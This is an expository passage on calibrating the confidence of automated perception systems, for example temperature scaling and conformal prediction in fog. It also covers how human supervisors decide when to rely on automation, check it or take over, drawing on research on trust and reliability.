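The simplest repair leaves the network as it is and adjusts its confidence afterwards. Guo and colleagues popularised a method called temperature scaling, which works in three steps:

1. Collect labelled examples that the network did not see in training.
2. Divide all the logits by one number, the temperature T, and find the value of T that gives the right answers the highest probability overall.
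3. Use the same T for every new case.

With a temperature of 2, the logits of 4, 2 and 0 in the earlier example become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence in "car" drops from 87% to 67%. "Car" is still the most probable class, so the answer doesn't change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also notes that the method has no effect on accuracy. In one test by Guo and colleagues, the method cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5 points to 1.3.

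Guo and colleagues assume that the examples used for calibration and the cases met later come from the same distribution. The 600 cases illustrate how calibration can fail otherwise. Suppose the system reports 98% confidence in all weather. Engineers who calibrate it only on clear days will find nothing to correct, because it is right 98% of the time in those conditions, and its confidence will stay 48 points too high in fog. If they calibrate it on all 600 cases together, the best temperature is about 1.77, which turns every 98% into 90%. The display will then be right on average, but too low on clear days and too high in fog.

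Ovadia and colleagues tested the method on images with 16 kinds of distortion at five levels of intensity. It kept the expected calibration error (ECE) low for mild distortions, but the error grew considerably as they got stronger. Averaging the predictions of several networks worked better on strongly distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

More recent results on bad weather are less favourable to both methods. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of correcting confidence in four segmentation systems already adapted to ACDC's images without using their labels. A temperature fitted on clear-weather images removed only 12 to 17% of the calibration error, and averaging several networks removed 20 to 23%. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that averaging improved the labelling of distorted images, including some with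 artificial fog, but did not reliably correct the confidence.

Li and colleagues' own method reduced the ECE by 42 to 47%. It trains a small extra network to choose a separate temperature for each pixel, using labelled clear-weather images and unlabelled bad-weather images. For one of the four systems, the ECE fell from 18.9 points to 10.6, compared with 15.7 for the ordinary temperature. This result is an average over fog, rain, snow and night, so it could hide errors that differ between conditions. The method also needs images of the bad weather in advance, so the results don't show how well it would work in weather for which its developers had no images.

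### Calibration by condition

Engineers can instead calibrate the system separately for each kind of weather. They sort the labelled examples into groups such as clear, rain and fog, then fit a temperature or calculate a success rate for each group. On the road, the system identifies the current weather and applies the matching correction. In the 600 cases, this method produces the display that shows 98% and 50%.

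A system's success rate is harder to estimate in rare weather, because there may be few examples. If the system is right in 50 of 100 foggy cases, its true success rate in fog could easily be anywhere from 40% to 60%. If it is right in 10 of 20, the range is roughly 28% to 72%.

The method also depends on identifying the weather correctly. Suppose the weather detector recognises 90 of the 100 foggy cases and mistakes 25 of the 500 clear ones for fog. The overall Brier score is then 0.071, still better than the 0.09 of the display that always shows 90%. But in the ten foggy cases that the detector missed, the driver sees 98% when the system is right only half the time. Taylor and colleagues found identifying the weather difficult in practice, and their attempts to estimate it from camera images alone failed to detect fog.

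Even a correct label, such as "fog", may be too broad. If the fog examples came mostly from thin mist, a correction based on them will be too optimistic in dense fog. Narrower groups would help, but each would contain fewer examples.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, chosen so that the set contains the right one at least a stated share of the time. In its basic form, it works as follows:

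1. For each of n labelled examples, calculate how badly the classifier did, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, find the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
3. For a new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than that value.

Most prediction sets contain one answer when the classifier is confident and usually right, and several when it is uncertain or often wrong. The method requires only that the new cases be exchangeable with the old ones, which means roughly that they could have come in any order from the same pool. The classifier's probabilities don't need to be calibrated.

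The promise applies to the average over that pool. A system that always gave one option would be right in 540 of the 600 cases, which is 90% coverage, even though its coverage in fog would be only 50%. To reach 90% in fog alone, where it can only guess between two options, it would usually have to give both. A driver who saw both could at least tell that the answer was uncertain.

Taylor and colleagues apply a related method, conformal risk control, to the score threshold above which a detector reports an object. For each kind of weather, the method chooses the highest threshold that satisfies

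[n ÷ (n + 1)] × R + 1 ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of labelled images, R is the average share of objects missed in them and α is the largest share of misses allowed. The extra term is an allowance for small samples. With α at 20% and 100 images, the detector may miss no more than 19.2% of objects in those images. With ten images the limit is 12%, and with three no threshold qualifies.

With one threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog, above the limit of 20%. Separate thresholds for each condition kept the misses between 18.8% and 19.4% in fog, rain, snow and sand. At night, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects with a threshold chosen on clear days. Separate thresholds brought this back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for any driver to use the display. The method can guarantee a miss rate in fog or at night,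 but it doesn't improve the detector itself.

It also can't guarantee a miss rate below 11 to 18%, because the detector missed that share of the objects even at the lowest threshold. The guarantee weakens as the weather departs from that in the calibration images, and nobody can calculate by how much without knowing how different the two are. Weather also persists, so during an hour's drive in dense fog the detector receives one dense-fog image after another, not a random mixture of all the fog images in the calibration set.

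### Detecting unfamiliar input

A detector for unfamiliar input scores how different each image appears to be from the training data. Engineers use familiar images to set a limit on the score, for example one that only 5% of those images exceed. When a new image exceeds the limit, the system can lower its confidence, switch to another sensor or alert the driver. Unlike calibration by condition, this method doesn't require engineers to name the weather or have labelled examples of it.

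Some versions use the classifier's own confidence as the score, so they miss unfamiliar images that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Others learn from examples of unfamiliar input, which helps only if the examples resemble what the system later receives.

Landgraf and colleagues measured how often a system's uncertainty catches its errors, which is separate from calibration. They flagged the more uncertain half of the pixels in each image and calculated what share of all the wrongly labelled pixels had been flagged. In their fog and rain tests, this share was about 85% for a conventionally trained network. It was barely above 60% for one that had also learned from unlabelled images, although that network labelled the images more accurately. In one image with dense artificial fog, both networks mistook the same area for a building. Only the conventionally trained network was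 highly uncertain there, so only it would have warned a supervisor watching for uncertainty.

Unfamiliar input is also not always a problem. Mahin and colleagues' detectors were trained without fog images, yet four of the five lost almost no accuracy on them and the fifth lost only 3%. Flagging all of those images as unfamiliar would have given the driver many needless warnings. Familiar input, in turn, can involve a hidden danger. When a pedestrian is behind a parked van, the scene looks familiar, and the system may be right to be 99% sure that the van is a van.

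## When to rely, check or take over

A driver who follows a system's advice and has an accident has not necessarily made a poor decision. An aid that is right nine times in ten may be well worth following, even though it will sometimes lead people into error. Researchers therefore need to judge what participants do in experiments by what the participants could have known at the time.

### Comparing the machine with the person

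Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses the miss rate and false-alarm rate of each, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how often failures occur. If right decisions cost nothing, the expected cost per case of using either one is

(p × m × C_miss) + ((1 − p) × f × C_false),

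where p is the share of cases with a failure, m is the miss rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and C_miss and C_false are the costs of the two errors. The job should go to whichever has the lower expected cost.

When both kinds of error are equally harmful, only the total number of errors matters, so the supervisor should rely on the automation whenever it is more likely than they are to be right in the same conditions. Suppose a camera system is right in 97% of cases in clear weather and 75% in fog, while its driver is right in 95% and 65%. The system's confidence should drop sharply in fog, but a driver who took over for that reason would raise the error rate from 25% to 35%. Low machine confidence justifies taking over only if the person can do better, perhaps because they can see something the camera can't. If visibility is poor for both, the driver can slow down, which gives both more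 time and makes an error less harmful.

The better choice can change when one kind of error does more harm than the other. The obstacle detector in the earlier example misses 30% of obstacles in fog and gives a false alarm in 15% of cases with no obstacle. Suppose a person watching the same road misses 50% but gives a false alarm in only 2%. If there is an obstacle in 1% of cases, the person is wrong about 2.5% of the time and the detector about 15%. The detector is still the better choice if a miss does more than about 64 times as much harm as a false alarm.

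The same reasoning applies to a single piece of advice. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) had participants search simulated buildings with help from a robot that reported whether there were gunmen inside. A search took about 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added a 20-second penalty. If the probability of gunmen is p, a search in light armour takes 3 + 20p seconds on average, so heavy armour is faster on average once p exceeds 20%.

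Suppose the robot is right 75% of the time when it reports no gunmen, but only 30% of the time when it reports gunmen (both figures are invented). The participant should wear heavy armour after either report, even though this means overriding the report that is usually right and following the one that is usually wrong.

Sometimes the best policy is to act on an alert whether or not the operator believes it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes an alert that a milk container is empty. The operator can start cleaning the container or inspect it first. Cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels, and a needless inspection costs 750. When the operator agrees with the alert, the probability that the container is empty is 99.997%, so the expected cost of cleaning is well under one shekel. Even an operator who suspects a false alert should start cleaning, because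 the sensor is much more reliable than the operator's judgment.

### What a check is worth

Supervisors can often check the automation before they decide. Take the invented system again: 98% right in clear weather, 50% in fog, and five clear cases for each foggy one. Suppose an error costs 100, and a check costs 5 and catches 80% of errors. The expected costs are:

| Policy | Clear case | Foggy case | Average |
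|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 2 | 50 | 10 |
| Always check | 5.4 | 15 | 7 |
| Check only in fog | 2 | 15 | 4.2 |

A supervisor who knows only that the system averages 90% should check every time, at a cost of 7 per case. One who also knows which cases are foggy can reduce the cost to 4.2. Knowing the condition is therefore worth about 2.8 per case, which is the most anyone should pay for a display that reveals it to a supervisor who can't otherwise tell.

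In general, a check pays for itself when

cost of the check < chance of an error × share of errors caught × cost of an error.

With these figures, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds 6.25%. The error rate averages 10% overall but is only 2% in clear weather, so a supervisor who knows only the average wastes checks on clear days.

The information about the condition doesn't have to be perfect. The weather detector described earlier flagged fog in 90 of 100 foggy cases and in 25 of 500 clear ones. A supervisor who checked whenever it flagged fog would lose about 4.9 per case, which keeps roughly three-quarters of the gain.

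Fog may also make the checks less effective. If they catch only 40% of errors in fog, checking only in fog results in a loss of 7.5 per case. Always checking results in a loss of 10.3, slightly more than never checking. The supervisor should still check in fog, because when the chance of an error is 50%, a check is worthwhile if it catches more than 10% of errors.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, sets out a rule for an operator who can follow an alarm, ignore it or check it, assuming that a check always reveals the truth. If q is the chance that the alarm is right and k is the cost of a check, checking is best when

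k ÷ (V_hit + C_miss) < q < 1 − k ÷ (V_silence + C_false),

where V_hit is the value of responding to a real problem and V_silence is the value of rightly doing nothing. If right responses are worth 1, errors cost 1 and a check costs 0.5, the operator should follow alarms that are right more than 75% of the time, ignore those that are right less than 25% of the time and check the rest. If a check costs 1, the two limits meet at 50% and checking never pays.

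When the hazard is serious, the lower limit falls almost to zero. If the penalty for a miss is 999 and the other values stay the same, an alarm is worth checking when it has more than a 0.05% chance of being right. The obstacle detector's alarms in fog are right only 4.5% of the time, but that is still well above the limit. However, the rule assumes that the penalty for checking is fixed, and a driver with only seconds to brake may not have time to check.

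### Telling right advice from wrong

Weighing up advice can make decisions worse. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, consider an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. The user knows that the aid makes mistakes, so they think about each piece of advice and reject half of it. They can't tell which half is wrong, and after a rejection they have less time to solve the problem themselves, so they get only 40% of those cases right. Their overall success rate is

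(0.7 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 55%,

which is worse than always accepting the aid's advice and worse than never looking at it.

Users who can spot some of the aid's errors may still do worse than if they accepted all its advice. If the user accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, success rises to 66%, still below the 70% from accepting everything. Accepting 90% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong would raise it to about 77%. Users can also do well by predicting their own success or failure. Lehner and colleagues calculate a success rate of 74% for someone who makes this prediction correctly 70% of the time and uses it to decide beforehand whether to use the aid, provided the prediction takes no time.

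Signal detection theory gives a measure of sensitivity that doesn't depend on response bias. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, use it for people and alarms that detect a signal. For a supervisor judging advice, the equivalent formula is

d' = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(misuse rate).

Here d' ("d-prime") is sensitivity. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The misuse rate is 100% minus the correct rejection rate. A supervisor with a d' of zero accepts right and wrong advice equally often.

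Suppose a new display changes a supervisor's decisions as follows:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 95% | 80% |
| Correct rejection | 30% | 62% |
| Misuse | 70% | 38% |
| d' | 1.64 − 0.52 = 1.12 | 0.84 + 0.31 = 1.15 |

Correct rejection has doubled, but d' is about 1.1 with both displays, so the supervisor has become more sceptical without becoming more discerning. An experiment that reported only correct rejection would make this look like a success. A display can also shift the bias the other way. This may have happened in Spain and Bliss's *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, where participants reported more targets, including more false ones, as the aid's stated confidence rose.

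A change in bias can still be useful if it happens in the right conditions. When there are only two options, a supervisor who rejects wrong advice is left with the right answer. If the invented system is right half the time in fog, the sceptical supervisor is right in 71% of cases, compared with 62.5% for the more accepting one. In clear weather, the sceptical supervisor is right in only about 80% of cases, whereas a supervisor who accepted all the advice would be right in 98%. A supervisor who accepted all the advice in clear weather and became sceptical in fog would be right in 93.5% of all cases, compared with 90% for one who always accepted it. An experiment that averaged results across weather conditions could miss this benefit.

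Meyer and Kuchar also calculate how much an alarm can add to a person's judgement. If both have a d' of 1, the best possible combination has a d' of about 1.3. Adding an alarm with a d' of 0.5 raises the person's d' from 1 to only 1.08. If the alarm has a d' of 2, adding the person raises that to only 2.06. To get these gains, the person must weight the alarm correctly, needing less evidence of their own when it sounds and more when it is silent. A person who trusts a weak alarm too much can do worse than they would alone, and one who trusts a strong alarm too little can do worse than the alarm would alone.

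People can fall well short of this standard. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* gave participants an aid with a d' of 3 that also displayed a certainty estimate. They performed almost as poorly as the least efficient models in the comparison predicted, and the data suggested that they greatly underused the aid.

Meyer and Kuchar's figures depend on the assumption that the person and the alarm receive independent information. This assumption fails for a driver and a camera in fog, because both lose sight of the same pedestrian. Lehner and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the aid is right whenever the user would be. They describe the harm from this overlap as small, but their comparison also changes the user's own success rate. If that rate stays at 60%, a user who accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice succeeds in 74% of cases when the user's and aid's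 errors are independent and 67% when they overlap completely. A radar that fails in different conditions from the driver may therefore be more useful than a camera with the same overall reliability.

### The 70% threshold

As a simpler guide, Wickens and Dixon (2007) proposed that an aid is likely to do more harm than good if it is right less than about 70% of the time. They compared people's performance with and without an imperfect aid in 35 sets of results. (Schuler says these came from 20 studies, but a later review for the Federal Aviation Administration counts 16.) In every study, participants could see the raw information and either knew that the aid made errors or had seen it make them.

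Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened performance and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few results scored 2 or −2 because performance also differed significantly between levels of reliability. They then fitted a straight line to the scores. It crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

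*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), the review for the Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies. It measured how much each aid helped or harmed instead of whether the difference was significant. The fitted line put the point where aids neither helped nor harmed at 65% reliability, close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate.

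Results for aids of similar reliability varied greatly between tasks. The table gives some of the effects that Rein and colleagues collected, in standard deviations, with positive figures where the aid helped:

| Task | Aid's reliability | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial visual search | 67% | +2.89 and +3.23 |
| Driving a car | 71% | +1.07 |
| Air traffic control | 67% | +0.07 |
| Operating an uninhabited aircraft | 64% | −0.42 to −0.78 |
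| Flying, aid prone to misses | 60% | −1.01 and +0.37 |
| Flying, aid prone to false alarms | 60% | −2.23 and −2.37 |

The harm appeared in studies where people had several tasks and the researchers measured a secondary task. Participants in the search and driving studies had only one task. An aid can do harm by drawing attention from other work, so a threshold estimated in a busy simulated cockpit may be too strict for someone with only one task.

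The two flying rows also suggest that the kind of error matters, since both aids were right 60% of the time. But false alarms are not always worse than misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did better at both detecting traffic conflicts and their other task when the aid gave four false alarms for every miss than when it gave equal numbers of each.

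A tool's measured reliability depends on which cases researchers count. Rein and colleagues tested whether a tool that warns air traffic controllers of future conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough. It passed the 65% threshold when they counted every pair of aircraft it rightly ignored, but failed when they counted none. If obstacles appear in 1% of cases, a detector that never gives an alarm is 99% reliable even though it misses every obstacle.

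A fixed threshold also ignores the person's ability. An aid that is right 65% of the time would help someone who is right 55% of the time alone, but following it would make someone who is right 90% of the time less accurate. In theory, a person who gave the aid's information exactly the weight it deserved, without diverting attention from anything else, would never do worse with the aid than without it, however unreliable it was. The invented system's 90% average is also well above the threshold, but that average is a poor guide to its reliability in fog.

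Schuler's own meta-analysis found that people tended to switch from following alarms to checking them when the alarms were right less than about 70% of the time. When no alarm sounded, they tended to start checking when silence was right less than about 60% of the time. Wickens and Dixon's threshold is also about 70%, though it answers a different question, and Schuler takes the similarity as a sign that people check appropriately. But the right point to switch depends on how much harm an error would do and how much effort a check takes. An operator who stopped checking at 70% reliability would be taking a large risk if the other 30% of cases included a missed pedestrian.

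## How operators judge reliability from experience and surroundings

To decide whether to follow a system, check it or take over, a supervisor needs some idea of how likely it is to be wrong in the current conditions. If the system has no confidence display and no one has told them where it is weak, they have to work this out from its past results and what they can see around them.

### Learning from results

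Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared eight models of how people estimate automation's reliability, including one with no learning. They used data from 240 students in three earlier experiments. Each student classified vessels on a map as one of six types, saw the automation's classification and accepted or rejected it. The student then learned the right answer and moved a slider to show how likely they thought the automation was to be right next time.

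The students did this 120 or 160 times. In most conditions the automation's reliability changed during the task, and nobody told them when. In one condition it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels. In another it dropped from 90% to 30% for 40 vessels and then recovered.

One of the models assumes that people treat reliability as fixed and count all right and wrong answers equally, however old they are. Someone who had seen 90 right answers out of 100 in clear weather, followed by 20 out of 40 in fog, would estimate the system's reliability at 110 ÷ 140, or about 79%, even though it was only 50% in the fog. This model fitted the students' judgements poorly because their latest experience had a much larger effect than the model allows.

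The delta rule gives recent results more weight. After each case,

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate),

where the result is 1 if the automation was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate, α, sets how far each result moves the estimate.

The best-fitting model, called the two-kernel delta rule, runs this sum twice, once with a low learning rate and once with a high one. The person reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that something has changed. They then report the fast estimate. In one condition, the average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 31 points for the threshold. With these values, and both estimates starting at 90%, the model gives:

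| Latest result | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Wrong | 87.3% | 58.5% | 28.8 points | 87.3% |
| Wrong | 84.7% | 38.0% | 46.7 points | 38.0% |
| Right | 85.1% | 59.7% | 25.4 points | 85.1% |

One error hardly changes how reliable operators judge the automation to be, a second in a row more than halves their estimate, and a single correct answer restores it. A delta rule with one learning rate could not reproduce both the strong effect of the latest result and the slower drift towards the automation's true reliability.

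Each rate has a drawback. If reliability falls from 90% to 50%, the slow estimate takes about 23 cases on average to drop halfway to the new level, and after 40 cases it is still 12 points too high. The fast estimate drops halfway in two cases but never settles. Even with reliability steady at 50%, it would typically be more than 20 points too high or too low.

The two-kernel rule fitted best in seven of the eight conditions, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and the exception was largely due to one unusual participant. But the rule describes groups better than individuals. One model clearly fitted best for 83% of the students. Among these, one of the two delta rules was the best fit for between 26% and 61%, depending on the condition. Others seemed to keep their estimate until the evidence against it was strong and then change it in one step. When reliability dipped only from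 90% to 70%, the model with no learning fitted best for 47%, some of whom may not have been trying to keep track.

The strong reaction to the latest result was not justified in this task. The researchers had fixed the number of right answers in each block of eight or ten vessels, so an error made the next answer slightly more likely to be right. But fog tends to last, so one error in fog is a reason to expect more, and a supervisor is right to react quickly.

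The students were also told the right answer every time, which few supervisors are. People usually discover a false alarm when they check it, but they may never discover a miss. If a detector stays silent and nothing happens, the driver cannot know that there was a pedestrian beside the road. Such experience will tend to make silence seem more trustworthy than it is.

### Lagging judgements

Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues reported two of the three experiments in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022). The students' estimates of the automation's reliability were inaccurate at first. They improved with experience but lagged behind the true reliability and never fully matched it. When reliability improved after a low period, students continued to underrate the automation.

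A supervisor who learns in this way will overestimate the automation's reliability when fog arrives and underestimate it when the fog lifts, because their estimate still reflects the earlier conditions. The first error encourages misuse and the second encourages disuse.

Students were more likely to accept advice when they rated the automation as more reliable than their own classification, which is roughly what the expected-value rule recommends when all errors do equal harm. But after they had experienced low reliability, their ratings and acceptance of advice diverged. An operator's reliability rating is therefore an uncertain guide to whether they will accept the system's next piece of advice, especially after a period of low reliability.

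The changes in those experiments were mostly large. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, looked at small ones. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Over the next 100 inspections its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 points lower, and participants pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had got worse. The fitted model gives these chances that a typical participant would have pressed it:

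| Loss of reliability | By 20 inspections, from 75% | By 20 inspections, from 90% | By 100 inspections, from 75% | By 100 inspections, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 5% | 3% | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 14% | 14% | 91% | 94% |

Tan and colleagues summarise the results as a threshold, the loss of reliability at which half of the reports would have come in. By 100 inspections, the threshold was 2.5 points for the aid that started at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that started at 90%. They suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first errors as chance.

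The table can also be interpreted more favorably. With the 75% aid, nearly a third of participants would have reported a failure when nothing had changed, and this readiness to report failures lowers the threshold. With the 90% aid, there were far fewer false reports, and participants were just as good at detecting a 10-point loss in reliability. Such a loss should be easier to notice with the 90% aid because it doubles the error rate, from 10% to 20%, while the 75% aid's error rate rises only from 25% to 35%.

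The slow start is also less of a human failing than it looks, because 20 inspections are too few to show a drop in reliability from 90% to 80%. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes two errors on average in 20 inspections, and one that is right 80% of the time makes four. Someone who counted perfectly and waited for a sixth error before reporting a drop would raise a false report about 1% of the time and detect a real drop only 20% of the time, not much better than the participants' 14%. A drop from 98% to 50%, as in the invented fog example, would show up much sooner, but the supervisor would still have to see some errors first, and on a road one of them could be a missed pedestrian.

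All the participants in Tan and colleagues' study also knew that the aid might get worse and had the job of watching for it. A supervisor who does not expect a change would probably take longer to report one.

### Several systems at once

Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, asked 96 people to monitor several automated displays, which were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the displays throughout the experiment. They detected failures about equally well on each display, and less well on all of them when the workload was high.

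If each display produced 100 outputs, the first would have 30 errors, the second 15 and the third 5. If a supervisor caught the same share of errors on each display, 60% of the missed errors would be on the first, which is the least reliable. Looking at that display more often should catch more errors overall, provided that each extra look is as useful as the ones before it.

Foroughi and colleagues interpret the result as system-wide trust, in which a person applies one opinion of the whole installation to every part. Eye movements alone can't establish this. Someone might know that one display is worse and still scan them all in turn, out of habit or because a failure on any would matter. It is also harder to keep track of three records than one. Strickland and colleagues, whose students had only one system and one task, suggest that busy operators may stop updating their estimates of reliability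 and fall back on old ones.

Participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws the supervisor's attention to the error, but a miss leaves the display looking normal, so the supervisor finds it only by checking something that gave no cause for concern. This matters for cameras in fog, whose errors are mostly misses.

### Reading the conditions

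In the vessel task, the automation's errors were unrelated to the vessel or its surroundings, so the students could judge the automation only by its record. In real use, errors often cluster in particular conditions. A driver who has seen a system fail in fog can be ready for errors the next time it is foggy, before any occur.

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, describe how ordinary memory could produce such an expectation. In their model, a person stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. When a new decision comes up, each stored experience gets a match score:

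match = log(Σ t_j^(−d)) + noise + P × (similarity to the present situation).

Here t_j is the time since each occasion the person had or recalled the experience, d is the rate at which memories fade, and P sets how much similarity counts. Recent, frequent and similar experiences score highest and get the most weight. In the simplest case, the expected outcome is the weighted average of the remembered outcomes.

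Suppose a driver remembers 20 clear-weather cases, 19 of them successes, and four foggy ones, two of them successes. With equal weights, the driver would expect the system to be right 21 times in 24, or 87.5%. If it is now foggy and each foggy memory gets ten times the weight of a clear one, the estimate becomes (19 + 20) ÷ (20 + 40), or 65%. That is still above the 50% the driver has seen in fog, because the clear days are so numerous that they pull it up. (The weights are invented.)

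Lebiere and colleagues fitted the model to a search task with images from uninhabited aircraft. For each search, participants chose help from an automated assistant, which answered at once but was right only 70% of the time, or from a human commander, who was always right but took five seconds. The model's choices resembled the participants', and its internal estimate of the assistant's reliability was close to their ratings. Strickland and colleagues found that models in which people recall a single past case did worse than the two-kernel rule in most conditions. This isn't evidence against Lebiere and colleagues' model, which takes a weighted average of many memories and so behaves much like a delta rule.

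What people learn also depends on how clear the link is between conditions and errors. Strickland and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others on error boundaries, the combinations of features for which an aid goes wrong. How well people and automation did together was affected by how simple the boundary was and whether the aid failed every time within it or only sometimes. Rain is a difficult case because no simple limit marks where a radar starts to fail, and heavy rain doesn't make it fail every time.

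*Driver compliance with automation reliability information regarding hazardous environmental circumstances* tested how people combine what they can see with what a car tells them. It presented 199 people aged 19 to 67 with 16 scenarios in which a character in a partially automated car switches the automation off. They rated how far they agreed with the decision. The scenarios covered every combination of four factors:

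- an indicator that was green (reliable) or orange (close to the automation's limit)
- very sunny weather or heavy rain
- clear or blurred road markings
- a straight road or bends

All four factors affected the ratings. On average, the indicator and the weather each made a difference whatever the state of the other, so participants took the light into account but did not rely on it alone.

Whether they should have combined the two depends on what the indicator measures. If it turned orange because of the rain, a driver who lowers their trust once for the light and again for the rain is counting the same evidence twice. If it measures something else, such as how well the camera can detect the road markings, the rain may be a separate reason for caution. A driver who doesn't know what the indicator measures can't tell which case applies. They also can't tell whether a green light in heavy rain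 means that the system has accounted for the rain or failed to detect it.

Interpreting the ratings also required taking into account people's gender, trust in automated vehicles and experience with them, so an average may describe few actual drivers. Agreeing with a character's decision also requires nothing further of the participant, whereas a driver who takes over in heavy rain then has to steer the car.

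### Telling operators in advance

Operators can learn from someone else which conditions make the automation less reliable, instead of waiting for errors. *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) examined how this information affects the way people detect failures and where they look. *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003) tested the approach with air traffic controllers. Their aid was very good at predicting conflicts between aircraft in normal traffic but less so when some aircraft departed from their flight plans. One group learned about this weakness beforehand.

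The controllers who knew about the weakness trusted the aid less in the traffic where it was weaker, so the training improved the match between trust and conditions. It did not improve overall performance. The trained controllers reported more real conflicts but also more false ones, which is a change in response bias. They were also more likely in general to accept the aid's judgements without question, which was usually right. Perhaps knowing where an aid is weak makes people more comfortable relying on it elsewhere.

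Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, found a performance benefit, but only under pressure. Their experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration had 16 participants, none of whom had used such tools before. In each of ten scenarios, participants had four minutes to send five aircraft around a storm while dealing with messages and congestion warnings. Each route earned a score based on weather, congestion and delay. Participants could look up these details for any route, but each request took three seconds.

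In eight scenarios, a tool recommended either one or three routes for each aircraft. When it was reliable and recommended a single route, that route was the best of the six available for four of the five aircraft. When it was unreliable, it never recommended the best route. The tool used one of two algorithms. Algorithm X was reliable only for eastbound flights, and Algorithm Y only for westbound ones.

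All the participants knew the tool's reliability would vary. Half of them, eight people, also saw three slides explaining the pattern and received a card summarising it. The direction and the algorithm appeared on the screen before each scenario, so these eight could tell in advance whether to trust the tool.

At low workload the two groups scored about the same. At high workload the trained group scored higher. Its members also distinguished more sharply between the good and bad scenarios when they rated the tool's performance out of ten:

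| | Unreliable scenarios | Reliable scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 4.03 | 7.19 |
| Untrained | 4.75 | 5.46 |

Woroch and colleagues conclude that knowing when to trust the tool helps only when people are too busy to look up the alternatives themselves. This is plausible, and it suggests that the training is most useful when operators most need the tool. But their data don't show it directly. If the trained group did better by following the tool selectively, we might expect the advantage of training to vary with the tool's reliability, and the researchers report no such effect on the scores.

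With eight people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect an effect of training only if it was very large, about 1.5 standard deviations or more. The difference at high workload was that large, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.6 standard deviations. This suggests that the training helped in this task, but the range is far too wide to tell how much. The overall difference between the groups, across both workload levels, was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested many combinations of factors and many questionnaire items, so a few of their positive results may be due to chance.

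The findings on workload and on the tool's reliability are firmer, because every participant worked under both levels of each. Scores fell when the tool was unreliable, most of all when people were also busy. Participants also reported relying on the tool more under high workload, but this statistically significant difference was tiny, with average ratings of 5.14 and 5.16 out of ten.

The conditions were also much simpler than weather. Two labels on the screen showed the trained participants which kind of scenario they were in, and no scenario fell between the two. A trained driver might know that a camera is unreliable in dense fog but still have to judge whether the fog ahead is dense enough to affect it. Woroch and colleagues point out that experienced traffic managers may also respond differently, because they have their own solutions and may keep to them even when the tool's are better.

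In a follow-up, Woroch and Zingale (2019, *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*) gave eight more novices the same information with screenshots instead of interactive exercises. They found no evidence that the interactive version had improved performance on the main task, though it had helped in the first practice scenario. A comparison this small could easily have missed a useful difference, so it doesn't show that slides are enough.

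### Supervising from a distance

An officer on a ship's bridge can see a fog bank ahead, feel the sea getting rougher and hear a change in the engine. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, expects decisions about uncrewed ships to be harder because remote operators on shore lack these physical cues and so depend more on the ship's technology.

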